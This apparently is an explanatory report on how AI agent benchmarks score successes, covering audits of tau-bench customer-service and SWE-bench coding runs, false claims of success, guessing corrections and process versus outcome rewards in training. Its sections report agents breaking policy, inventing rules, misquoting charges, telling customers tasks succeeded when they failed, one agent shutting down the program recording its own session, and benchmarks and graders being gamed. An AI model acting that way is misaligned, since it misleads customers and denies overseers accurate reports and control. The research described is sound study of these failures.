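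OpenAI and ARC Prize had disagreed about this in the summer. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 7.8 per cent on the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when the company retained the reasoning and compressed old context, Sol solved all six levels of one game. No leading model had got past the first level of that game on the official harness. ARC Prize replied that its scores used a standard approach to keep comparisons fair. It now reports both kinds of result and labels them.

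Some harnesses supply more than memory. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because the human players had no such help. But the model wrote the programs itself, so it deserves more credit than if the harness had supplied them, even if it could not have succeeded without them.

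Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an agent that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of a separate ARC-AGI-3 competition. The agent used a smaller, openly available model, ran on limited hardware without internet access, and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. Frieder attributes its results to many complementary choices in design and training, not to any single component. An operator who wants to reuse such an agent should therefore credit the whole combination and test it again after replacing any part.

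## What audits of successful agent runs have found

Dividing up the credit for a success makes sense only if the run really succeeded. In 2026, two groups of researchers re-examined runs that benchmarks had marked as successful. One group studied customer service runs, and the other studied programming runs. Both found many faults that the final results did not show, and the programming group called its worst runs lucky.

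### Customer service runs that broke the rules

τ-bench gives an agent a company's written policy and tools for reading and changing the company's database. The agent talks to a customer simulated by another language model, and passes mainly if the database ends up in the right state. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined airline and retail runs by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, each of which attempted every task four times. GPT-5 applied six checks to each run, using the policy, the answer key and the full transcript.

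| Check | What the agent must do | Failure in a run that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | Follow the company's rules | Mistral changed a flight's destination, which the policy forbids |
| Policy faithfulness | Describe the rules correctly | Kimi invented a 48-hour free cancellation window |
| Execution consistency | Do what it says it does | The customer agreed to a transfer, but Mistral never made it |
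| Data faithfulness | Report what its tools returned | Mistral quoted a total of $282 when the figures implied $542 |
| Intent adherence | Respect the customer's stated wishes | Mistral offered a transfer that the customer had refused |
| Question fulfilment | Answer direct questions or explain why not | GPT-5 transferred a customer without answering a question |

Each check gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Cao and colleagues multiply the six results by the benchmark's own result, so a run that fails any check no longer counts as a success.

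| Model and domain | Success rate | After the checks | Share of successes cancelled | Four successes in four | After the checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
| Kimi, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
| Mistral, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% | 3% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18% | 2% |

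Between 27 and 78 per cent of the successes broke a rule, misinformed the customer or ignored what the customer had asked for. GPT-5 succeeded in all four attempts on 58 per cent of the retail tasks, but on only 24 per cent after the checks. Mistral scored higher than Kimi in retail on the original benchmark, but lower after the checks.

Some of the faults were serious. Mistral quoted a customer $69 for a ticket upgrade, and after the customer agreed, it charged $209 to their gift card. GPT-5 looked up a woman who claimed to be a Gold member and found that she had a regular membership, but still described her as a Gold member when it transferred her to a human representative, who might have paid her compensation she was not entitled to. Other faults were slight, such as telling a customer that basic economy tickets cannot be modified without mentioning the exception for cabin upgrades. The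 rule cancels the success in all these cases, and Cao and colleagues suggest that a future version could weight faults by risk.

Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that GPT-5 had judged faulty and agreed with it about 124 of them. Counting only those 124, about 25 per cent of GPT-5's airline successes were faulty, 35 per cent of Kimi's and 75 per cent of Mistral's. But they didn't read the successes that GPT-5 had accepted, so nobody knows how many faults it missed. Some of the runs it judged were also its own, and language models tend to favour their own output.

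*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) covers 2,160 runs on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In 11 of the runs that human annotators checked, the agent had changed the database when the policy forbade it. One model judge passed at least 10 of those 11 runs, even when given the policy. A stronger judge caught all 11 when given the policy, but it also marked most of the correct runs as failures.

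The labels for individual faults are less certain than the totals. In two of their detailed case studies, Cao and colleagues examine the same task, in which a customer asks to add insurance to an existing booking. They say GPT-5 was right to refuse because customers can't add insurance after booking, yet they fault Mistral for inventing that restriction. Both runs had other faults, so this inconsistency doesn't change the count.

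### Coding runs called lucky

*AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) studied eight models that used the same harness to repair software in 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A run passes if the repaired program passes the task's tests. The study scored the 1,136 passing runs from the 47 tasks that had at least five such runs.

Their system, AgentLens, judges a run by comparing it with other runs that passed.

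1. It labels each step as exploration, implementation, verification or orchestration, which means bookkeeping and planning. Reading a file counts as exploration before the agent has edited it and as verification afterwards.
2. It merges several passing runs on the same task into a branching map. Runs that start in the same way share a path until they diverge. The run it is scoring is never part of the map.
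3. It compares the run with the map and gives it a score from 0 to 100.

The score is

0.25 × coverage + 0.25 × coherence + 0.18 × stages + 0.12 × workflow + 0.10 × alignment + 0.10 × outcome,

where each part runs from 0 to 100. Coverage is the share of the closest path that the run matches. Coherence is high if the agent moves forward from exploring to editing to testing, and falls if it goes backwards or keeps repeating the same edit. The next three parts compare the run's stages, their order and its individual steps with the map. Outcome is 100 for every run that passed.

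Sahoo and colleagues call a passing run Ideal if it scores at least 70, Solid if it scores from 47 up to 70, and a "Lucky Pass" if it scores less than 47. Of the 1,136 passing runs, 20.2 per cent were Ideal, 69.1 per cent were Solid and 10.7 per cent (122 runs) were Lucky Passes. Every passing run gets 10 points for its outcome, so a Lucky Pass earns fewer than 37 of the other 90 points.

The cut-off comes from a pilot study of 278 runs, which used a similar score without the outcome component. Sahoo and colleagues found that a score of 46.4 best separated passing runs from failing ones, then rounded it up and applied it to the new score. A Lucky Pass is therefore roughly a passing run that scores like a failing one. The resemblance is loose, because on the main set of tasks a passing run would outscore a failing run only about 77 per cent of the time.

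| Model | Runs that passed | Lucky share of passing runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.6% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.9% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.9% | 15.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 4.1% |

The overall Lucky share depends somewhat on which runs go into the maps. It was 8.3 per cent when Sahoo and colleagues rebuilt each map from five runs by other models, and 9.2 per cent when they also excluded Lucky runs.

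AgentLens sorts the Lucky runs into five categories. A token is a word or part of a word, and the number of tokens largely determines what a run costs.

| Category | Runs | Share | What the agent did | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | 15.6% | Made a repair within eight steps and never tested it | 34,000 |
| Brute-force convergence | 42 | 34.4% | Kept trying until something worked | 857,000 |
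| Incomplete implementation | 41 | 33.6% | Repaired part of the problem, and the tests missed the rest | 162,000 |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | 4.1% | Searched at length without focus | 1,377,000 |
| Divergent but valid | 15 | 12.3% | Solved the problem in a different way | 233,000 |

### How much of this was luck

Few of these successes were clearly accidental. The two sets of findings mix broken rules, untidy work, results that look correct only because the tests are weak, and true accidents.

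**Broken rules.** GPT-5 was right to leave the database alone when it relayed the false claim of Gold membership, and nothing suggests that it did so by accident. But it did another part of its job badly, and the benchmark didn't test that part. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes a more extreme example, in which an agent shut down the program that was recording its own session and still got credit for solving the task.

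Some rule violations barely matter. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examines τ²-bench runs with perfect scores. Claude broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message in 128 of its 140 runs. In a few cases, an agent ignored an instruction to use the calculator and added $248 and $259 itself to get $507. The sum is correct, and if the model adds reliably, it did not get the answer by luck.

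An agent's correct action is lucky when the agent skipped a check that could have changed its decision. Suppose an airline allows a cancellation only if the customer has insurance, and the agent cancels without looking. If the customer turns out to be insured, the cancellation is correct by luck but unjustified. Such cases may be fairly common. Im cites a study of τ²-bench's airline tasks by Rabinovich and colleagues, which found that 8 to 17 per cent of the calls that changed the database involved a policy violation even though the final state was correct.

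An agent that keeps trying until something works may be using a safe method. Suppose each attempt at a repair has a 30 per cent chance of working, independently of the others, and the agent can tell when one has worked. It will then find a working repair within ten attempts about 97 per cent of the time. The method is wasteful, but its success is not due to luck. It requires good tests and mistakes that the agent can undo, so it is unsuitable for issuing refunds.

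Runs with excessive exploration are even harder to call lucky. GPT-4.1 used 100 steps and 2.6 million tokens on a one-line repair to Django, a tool for building websites. It had made the repair and run the tests successfully by step 43, then spent the other 57 steps looking through the same folders. Those extra steps cost money but did not make the repair less reliable.

Runs with high scores can be untidy too. AgentLens found loops back to earlier work in 47.6 per cent of Ideal runs and 18.0 per cent of Lucky ones. Blind retries were about equally common in both, but where they occurred, they wasted an average of 11.4 steps in Lucky runs and 2.7 in Ideal runs.

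Claude Opus 4.6 had more than four times GPT-4o's share of Lucky Passes, yet it passed more than twice as often. Even without its Lucky Passes, it solved the tasks in about 63 per cent of its runs, compared with 33 per cent for GPT-4o. If Lucky Passes were mostly flukes, we might expect a model with so many of them to be unreliable. The comparison is rough, since the models differ in many other ways, but the Lucky share would be a poor guide for an operator choosing between these two.

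Claude Opus 4.6 also produced 17 of the 19 minimal and unverified repairs. Sahoo and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. They may be right, because testing usually takes little effort and the model failed 23 per cent of its runs. But the model could also have seen at once what was wrong and fixed it in a few steps, as a good programmer can. The repair would then come from skill, and the mistake would be not checking it.

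The 15 divergent but valid runs shouldn't count as lucky. In one of them, GPT-5.2-Codex reproduced a bug in Sphinx, a documentation program, fixed it and checked the fix. The run scored 37 because few earlier runs had taken that approach. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that such scores partly reflect gaps in the map. Excluding the 15 runs lowers the Lucky share from 10.7 to 9.4 per cent.

**Results that only look correct.** If a repair is incomplete but passes the tests, the agent has failed, so the run isn't a lucky success. Up to 41 of the Lucky Passes may be of this kind. But AgentLens assigns the category automatically, largely from how little a run has in common with the map, so some of these repairs may be complete. More thorough tests would show which ones are.

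In another task, which involved a bug in Requests, a library for fetching web pages, AgentLens reports that two runs passed without editing the library. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a script to reproduce the bug, and GPT-4.1 spent 34 steps reading and searching. Either the tests can pass without a repair or AgentLens failed to recognise one. Running the tests on the original program could show which explanation is right.

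Weak tests are a known problem with SWE-bench Verified. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, cite earlier work showing that agents could pass 5.2 per cent of its tasks without a correct repair. They also report that an agent could score 100 per cent on SWE-Lancer, another programming benchmark, without solving any tasks.

The clearest accidental passes came from a fault in τ-bench's simulated customer. In one run, a customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a basic economy ticket, which the policy did not allow. Mistral offered to cancel it anyway and asked for confirmation. The simulated customer agreed, but included the marker that ends the conversation in the same message. The conversation ended before Mistral could cancel the ticket, so the database stayed correct and the run passed.

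This success was lucky on any account, but it isn't a Gettier case, because Mistral had no good grounds for its action. It had even listed the reasons the ticket didn't qualify for a refund.

GPT-5's run on the same task ended in the same way. GPT-5 had correctly refused to cancel or change the ticket and had offered to book a new one, which the policy allowed. The customer accepted but ended the conversation before GPT-5 could make the booking. This accident saved GPT-5 from failing unfairly, because the answer key treated any change to the database as a mistake. Cao and colleagues did fault the run because GPT-5 had earlier tried to transfer the customer against her wishes, but they thought its service was otherwise excellent.

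### The agent that did nothing

Mistral passed by taking no action at the right moment. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent can pass some τ-bench tasks without ever acting. In these tasks, the user asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent is supposed to recognise this and refuse. An agent that returns only empty responses also leaves the database unchanged, and the benchmark counts that as a success.

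The do-nothing agent scored 38 per cent on the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35 per cent. It would also have beaten some stronger models. On the same 50 tasks, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports scores of 30 per cent for GPT-5 with one general-purpose harness and 54 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1.

This agent closely resembles Russell's stopped clock, which always shows the same time and is right when the actual time happens to match. The agent does the same thing whatever the customer asks, so its fault shows only when the customer asks for something the airline should do.

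The score also makes other agents' results harder to interpret. An agent that passes a task calling for a refusal may have understood the policy, or it may have become confused and stopped. Reviewers can tell which happened only by reading the transcript. The benchmark's maintainers have since released corrected tasks as τ³-bench and marked the original as outdated, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*.

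### What re-running these cases would add

Both groups worked mainly from records of what agents had done, which don't show what the agents would have done in nearby cases.

Repeating the same task is the easiest way to start. *Divergent Paths* (2026) reports 50 runs by each of three models on 200 tasks from τ²-bench, chosen through a preliminary screening. GPT-5-mini both succeeded and failed on 123 of the tasks, Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking on 111 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 94. So on roughly half of these tasks, a model that succeeded in one run failed in another.

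Researchers could already answer part of the question with Sahoo and colleagues' data, which include an average of nearly five runs per model on each task. If Lucky Passes are flukes, a model that gets one should fail its other runs of that task more often than a model that gets a Solid or Ideal pass. If the failure rates are the same, the label mostly measures how untidy a run was.

Repeating the task would not expose every accidental success. If the simulated customer tends to agree and hang up in the same message, Mistral could pass the cancellation task repeatedly without ever refusing. To detect these cases, the tester has to change whatever might have made the success accidental.

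| What happened | What to change | What a failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| The agent skipped a required check | The fact it should have looked up, such as whether the customer has insurance | It had been right by luck |
| The agent succeeded by trial and error | The details of the bug | Its method works only on some bugs |
| The agent may have made a partial repair | The tests, while keeping the same repair | The original result was wrong |
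| The conversation ended before the agent acted | The simulated customer, so that the agent gets another turn | The agent would have broken the rule |

Another possible accident is that an agent comes across the answer during the test. In *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, Luo and Peng (2026) tested for this by running matched versions of the same question, one with the correct answer available to the agent and another with a wrong answer in the same place. In one set of experiments, agents scored 19.1 to 25.9 percentage points higher with the correct answer than with the wrong one. Agents that had worked out the answers for themselves would have scored about the same in both versions, so the difference shows that many successes depended on the planted answer being right.

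### Agents that announce success after failing

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) looked at the opposite problem, in which an agent fails but tells the customer that it has succeeded, which Advani calls false success. For example, an airline agent might say that it has processed a $686 refund when the database has no record of one. These cases can't overlap with the faulty successes that Cao and colleagues found, because Advani examined only runs that had failed the benchmark, while Cao and colleagues examined only runs that had passed.

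It isn't luck either, because these agents did not do the right thing at all.

Advani collected 9,876 runs by eight models on τ²-bench, 1,730 of which failed. In 616 of the failures, or 36 per cent, the agent's last message claimed success. The share ranged from 13 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 79 per cent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking's written reasoning tended to explain why the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. Advani sorted the messages by searching for phrases such as "successfully" and "all set", and human readers agreed with the result in 91.5 per cent of a sample of 200.

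He found the same problem in AppWorld, a set of tasks with everyday apps in which some agents record whether they think they have succeeded. When these agents failed and recorded a verdict, the verdict was success 75.8 per cent of the time. This figure doesn't depend on interpreting the agents' wording.

Customers and operators may not notice such failures for some time. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that 78 per cent of observed failures on τ²-bench's airline tasks were silent, meaning that the database was wrong but no error appeared. Advani tested five model judges with various instructions, and they did only slightly better than chance at telling false successes from real ones, apparently because they took a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had finished the job. When each method could flag 10 per cent of runs for human review, a simple statistical classifier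 trained on the wording of the runs caught 72 per cent of the false successes, while the best judge caught 13 per cent.

False success made up 3 per cent of failures in τ²-bench's telecom tasks, compared with 45 per cent in airline and 48 per cent in retail. Telecom was the only domain where the simulated customer also had tools and could check whether a repair had worked. Advani suggests that this may discourage false claims, but with only one such domain, the difference could have another cause.

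## Scoring the result, the process or both

Examiners were correcting scores for luck long before anyone tested AI agents. Suppose a model gets 70 per cent of a set of four-option questions right. If it knows some of the answers and picks at random on the rest, a quarter of its guesses will be correct, so

score = known + 0.25 × (1 − known)

and therefore

known = (0.70 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 0.60.

On this account the model knew 60 per cent of the answers, guessed at the other 40 per cent and got a quarter of those right, for a total of 70 per cent. *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)* (Frary, 1988) describes the usual correction, which subtracts a proportion of the wrong answers from the right ones. With four options the proportion is a third, so the corrected score is 70 − 30 ÷ 3, which is again 60.

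AI testers still use the correction. *FactoryBench* (2026), which tests how well models understand industrial machines, applies it so that different kinds of question count equally. A score of 0.5 on a set of true-or-false judgments becomes 0, because guessing would earn as much. The same score on four-option questions becomes 0.33.

The calculation assumes that the model either knows an answer or picks at random from all four options. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called this assumption "usually totally implausible". If the model can always rule out two options, it will guess right half the time when it doesn't know the answer. A score of 70 per cent is then consistent with knowing 40 per cent of the answers and guessing another 30 per cent correctly. A model that knows 70 per cent of the answers and has false beliefs about the rest gets the same score without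 any luck. The *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions* adds that people differ in their willingness to gamble, which weakens the calculation further.

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) makes it harder to answer by elimination. It pools the options for several questions, so a model facing five four-option questions chooses each answer from 20. A model that recognises the right answer scores just as well, provided that no other answer in the pool also fits the question, but one that was choosing the least implausible of four options now has many more plausible ones to reject. The paper calls the resulting drop in accuracy the elimination credit. Pooling also cuts the chance of guessing all five answers correctly from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1.9 million.

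None of this transfers well to agents. A refund agent can only approve or refuse, so random guessing would be right half the time. But the agent with the stale file isn't guessing at random. It is right on about 20 per cent of 26-day returns, so the correction implies that it knows (0.2 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or minus 60 per cent, of the answers. For an agent repairing a program, random typing would almost never work, so there is nothing to subtract even if some of its repairs were accidents. A better baseline is the score of a deliberately useless agent, such as the one that passed 38 per cent of τ-bench's airline tasks by doing nothing. Even this baseline only helps estimate how many successes were lucky, and a tester who wants to know *which* ones were has to look at the runs.

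### Four ways to score the same runs

Suppose two agents handle the same five refund requests. For each request, a grader checks whether the decision was correct and whether the agent opened the current policy, looked up the product's category, read the return date, and told the customer which rule applied.

| Request | Agent A's decision | A's checks passed | Agent B's decision | B's checks passed |
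|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 4 of 4 | Correct | 4 of 4 |
| 2 | Correct | 4 of 4 | Correct | 3 of 4 |
| 3 | Correct | 4 of 4 | Correct | 3 of 4 |
| 4 | Correct | 0 of 4 | Wrong | 4 of 4 |
| 5 | Wrong | 0 of 4 | Wrong | 4 of 4 |

On requests 2 and 3, B did not tell the customer which rule applied. On requests 4 and 5, the warehouse had recorded the wrong return date, and nothing in the record showed the error. B relied on the record and decided both requests wrongly. A approved both refunds without looking anything up and happened to be right about request 4.

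| Scoring design | Agent A | Agent B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result only | 80% | 60% | A |
| Process only (share of checks passed) | 60% | 90% | B |
| Result, cancelled by any failed check | 60% | 20% | A |
| Weighted sum, half result and half process | 70% | 75% | B |

The order changes with each row. Five runs are far too few to rank real agents, but the orders would still differ if the same pattern continued for five thousand runs.

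Cancelling a result rightly removes A's lucky success, but it also removes two of B's successes for a missing explanation, which had no bearing on whether the refund was due. If only the first three checks could cancel a result, both agents would score 60 per cent. Choosing which faults cancel a success therefore needs as much thought as deciding whether any should.

The weighted sum depends just as much on its weights. B scores higher than A if the result counts for less than 60 per cent of the total, and lower if it counts for more. A weighted sum also lets good conduct make up for a wrong result, which is reasonable if a person will review the decision but much less so if the money has already gone.

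A company choosing between agents mostly needs their results on a large sample of its own orders. With enough orders, accidental successes and failures tend to even out, and A's habit of approving refunds blindly will show up as wrong payments. The company could also use a weighted sum, with costs as the weights. If a wrong decision costs $50 and an unexplained one costs $2, A's five runs cost $54 and B's cost $104. But B's mistakes came from the warehouse's records, so a company about to fix its records should probably buy B.

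Cancellation is more suitable for deciding whether to release an agent, because a few serious violations can outweigh many correct refunds. The tester should still count violations separately, because the cancelled score doesn't show violations in runs that had already failed. On request 5, for example, A broke the rules and B followed them, yet both score zero because both decisions were wrong.

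Accountability depends on the process score. A justified decision can turn out badly, so someone asking who was at fault for B's two wrong decisions needs to know whether B acted reasonably on the information it had. In this case, the fault was in the warehouse.

### Code that a maintainer would accept

Graders can also make the result harder to achieve by accident. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, tests whether a software project's maintainers would accept an agent's code into the project. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), maintainers write the tasks themselves and spend more than 40 hours on each. They mark a criterion as a blocker if failing it would stop them from accepting the code. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Any other solution gets a weighted sum of the criteria it meets, including minor ones such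 as readability. The benchmark therefore combines two of the designs above.

Some of the criteria catch code that works by accident or only for now. If an agent writes a test for its repair, the grader runs that test on the original, faulty program, and the test must fail. A test that passes there would pass with or without the repair. In another task, the agent had to send every warning message through one new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the function and the remaining lines straight to the error output. The function currently writes to the error output too, so the program behaves correctly, but a later change to the function would affect only the first line of the warning.

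Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has 43 per cent more blocking criteria than the previous version and puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if a request describes a bug in one part of a program and a similar part has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both. At launch Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5 per cent, compared with 54.6 per cent on the previous version. SWE-2 fell from third to sixth of the eight models that Cognition compared, and from 50.0 to 23.9 per cent. The new tasks are also larger, so stricter grading may explain only part of the change.

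FrontierCode still scores the result, since its graders read the finished code and not the run that produced it. An agent that stumbled on good code would therefore get full marks. But the code has to meet a long list of conditions, whereas a test might impose only one, so accidental successes should be rarer.

### When the score becomes a reward

Scoring a few runs wrongly makes an evaluation slightly inaccurate, but in training it can change the agent. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a reward for each attempt at a task, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. If the reward depends only on the result, the agent becomes more likely to repeat the faulty steps that led to an accidental success.

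One widely used method, GRPO, samples several answers to the same problem and compares each answer's reward with the average for the group. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) points out that GRPO applies the same adjustment to every word of an answer, so it cannot distinguish the steps that produced a correct answer from those that were irrelevant or wrong.

In an example from *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a model has to find the area of a circle with a radius of 2. It uses 2πr, the formula for the circumference, and gets 4π. The correct formula, πr², also gives 4π, so the model receives its reward and becomes more likely to use the wrong formula again.

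Whether the mistake lasts depends on the other training problems. With a radius of 3, the wrong formula gives 6π and the right one gives 9π, so the same kind of reward will penalize the mistake. A lucky method does lasting damage mainly when the training tasks rarely include cases where it fails. If every training order came from the shop's fifth category, a refund agent would learn to trust the stale file, and nothing in training would correct it.

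Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, put the problem in a formula. Let α be the probability that a model reasons soundly, and ε the probability that unsound reasoning gives the right answer anyway. If sound reasoning always succeeds, the average reward is

α + ε(1 − α).

With α at 0.5 and ε at 0.2, the average reward is 0.6, and one in six rewarded answers comes from unsound reasoning. Training can raise the average reward to 0.7 by increasing α to 0.625, which is what the trainer wants, or by increasing ε to 0.4, which makes the model better at reaching right answers through unsound reasoning.

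### What step-by-step feedback added

The obvious remedy is to reward the steps as well. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two approaches, using school maths problems. Models that learned from final answers got almost as many problems right as models that learned from worked steps, with error rates of 16.6 and 14.8 per cent respectively in one comparison.

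The methods differed in how often their reasoning contained mistakes. Human raters checked for these in solutions that had reached the right answer. Among models trained directly on final answers without first training on human solutions, the best made a mistake in 12.4 per cent of these solutions, compared with 3.8 per cent for the best process-based method. Grading only the answers would have missed most of that gap.

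A model trained only on results can still learn to judge steps. Uesato and colleagues also trained a reward model, a second model that scores solutions, using only labels for whether the final answer was right. Its scores agreed more closely with human judgments of the steps than with the labels it had learned from. Training against this reward model reduced the share of flawed solutions to 5.5 per cent. They warn that this may be specific to the problems they used, where recognising a sound solution may be easier than predicting which unsound ones will reach the right answer.

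The following year, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) found a clearer advantage for process feedback. Hunter Lightman and colleagues trained reward models on between 1 and 200 solutions to each maths problem. The models that learned from labels on individual steps did better than those that learned from results, whatever the amount of data. This comparison was about models that grade solutions, whereas the earlier study was mainly about models that solve problems. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset may exaggerate how often wrong reasoning reaches a right answer.

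A later theoretical result suggests that the advantage of learning from steps may not be fundamental. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, if the data cover the relevant situations well enough, learning from results needs more data than learning from steps by at most a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps. If that factor grew with the square of the number of steps, a 50-step task might need 2,500 times as much data. The theorem is only about the amount of data needed, so it doesn't solve the problem of a reward that counts lucky actions as successes.

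### Whether graders notice a lucky answer

Hand-labelling every step is slow, so trainers increasingly leave the grading to models. Wang and colleagues set out to test whether such graders detect bad reasoning behind a right answer. They first collected models' responses to 2,500 questions in science, mathematics and engineering, and human annotators found that 16.98 per cent of the responses reached the right answer by a flawed derivation. For one small maths model, Ye and colleagues report that Claude judged 26.28 per cent of the correct answers, rather than of all responses, to contain flawed reasoning. Both groups treat these as lucky or spurious successes, but some may not be, because a model can make a mistake in a step that its answer doesn't depend on.

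PRIME is a set of 2,530 solutions that 18 experts labelled for both the answer and the derivation. When a flawed derivation happens to reach the correct answer, a grader passes the test only if it rejects the solution.

| Grader | Share of lucky answers it rejected |
|---|---|
| CompassVerifier | 4.7% |
| Sci-Verifier | 9.1% |
| xVerify-9B-C | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 36.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.9% |

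The first three are specialised answer checkers, and they did much worse than general models that reason before they judge. The figures probably understate how well graders do on ordinary work, because Wang and colleagues made the test hard by keeping only solutions on which GPT-OSS-120B gave conflicting answers over eight attempts. That selection partly explains why the model scored near 50 per cent. Across the whole test, which includes sound solutions and wrong answers, the best grader was right 88.6 per cent of the time.

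They then used GPT-OSS-120B as the grader in training and gave a reward only when it accepted both the answer and the derivation. This turns the cancelled-result design into a reward. Compared with rewarding the answer alone, it raised the average score on seven tests from 37.1 to 41.7 per cent for a model with 8 billion parameters, and from 43.2 to 47.1 per cent for one with 14 billion. Even a grader that misses many lucky answers can apparently improve training. But the larger model's score on one of the seven tests, SuperGPQA, fell from 41.3 to 31.6 per cent.

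Graders that did better on PRIME also tended to train better models. The relationship was strong (R² above 0.9 for both model sizes), although it rests on only five graders.

### Letting the result limit the process score

Adding a process score to the reward can make a model less accurate, because training reinforces whatever the grader scores highly. When Ye and colleagues trained models on a weighted blend of process and result scores, the models learned to write long, repetitive solutions full of easy steps, which raised their average score per step. Their accuracy fell below that of models trained on results alone.

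PROF, a method from Ye and colleagues, therefore uses the process score to choose which examples the model learns from, and keeps the score out of the reward.

1. The model writes more solutions to each problem than training needs.
2. A process reward model scores every step.
3. PROF discards the correct solutions with the lowest process scores. One version also discards the wrong solutions with the highest.
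4. The model trains on what is left, and the reward depends only on the result.

VeriGate, by Agrawal and colleagues, is stricter and uses process scores only when every answer in a sampled group is wrong, because comparing results then teaches the model nothing. If a group includes both right and wrong answers, the result alone decides the reward. All-wrong groups are common on hard problems. A model with a 5 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail eight attempts in a row about 66 per cent of the time.

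| Method and model size | Test | Result only | Process blended in or used alone | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROF, 7 billion | Average of five maths tests | 49.9% | 47.3% (blended) | 51.7% |
| VeriGate, 1.5 billion | GSM8K, school maths | 71.1% | 31.2% (alone) | 72.1% |
| VeriGate, 1.5 billion | AMC, competition maths | 15.1% | 3.6% (alone) | 27.7% |
| VeriGate, 7 billion | MATH-500 | 61.7% | 61.0% (alone) | 62.3% |

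Replacing the result with the process score greatly harmed the smaller VeriGate model but hardly harmed the larger one. On a set of hard problems, Agrawal and colleagues compared a model trained on process scores alone with VeriGate's model, using the grader from training and a second grader that had played no part in it. The first model scored 0.51 with the training grader and 0.03 with the second, while VeriGate's model scored 0.20 and 0.14. Both solved fewer than 2 per cent of the problems, so the first model had learned to score well with the training grader in particular.

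*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) keeps the process score in the reward but limits how much it can help a wrong answer. Its method, PROGRS, subtracts the average process score of the wrong answers in a group from each wrong answer's score. The process score can then raise some wrong answers relative to others, but on average it doesn't raise them relative to correct ones. In the paper's example, a model must find the largest value of an expression in four variables. It assumes that all four are equal and gets 0.75, when the correct answer is about 0.81. The solution is well organised and earns a process score of 0.736. The wrong answers to this problem averaged 0.643, so PROGRS reduces the solution's bonus to 0.093.

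With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, PROGRS scored 74.9 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 69.7 per cent for training on results. On AMC problems the scores were 59.0 and 52.0 per cent.

Only some of these methods address luck. VeriGate ignores the process whenever some answers in a group are right and others wrong, so the circle solution would still receive its full reward. It is meant to help a model that keeps failing. PROGRS gives a lucky answer a somewhat smaller bonus than a sound one. PROF removes lucky successes, and the PRIME reward gives them zero.

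In a test, PROF's filter discarded half of the correct solutions and caught 65.9 per cent of those with flawed reasoning, whereas discarding half at random would have caught 50 per cent. Out of 1,000 correct solutions, about 263 would be flawed. The filter would remove 173 of these along with 327 sound ones, and the flawed share of the remainder would fall from 26 to 18 per cent. That is a useful reduction, but it involves discarding 44 per cent of the sound solutions.

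Training on results alone also seems to have reduced flawed reasoning. Claude found flaws in 8 per cent of correct answers from the model trained only on results and 6 per cent of those from the one trained with PROF. The earlier figure of 26 per cent came from the model before training and from a different sample, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that, on varied maths problems, rewarding results weakens more bad reasoning than it reinforces.

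All these experiments used small models and problems with checkable answers. They didn't test whether the methods would help an agent that reads files, pays refunds and takes fifty steps. It is also harder to judge whether a step is sound when that depends on a policy file than when it depends on algebra.

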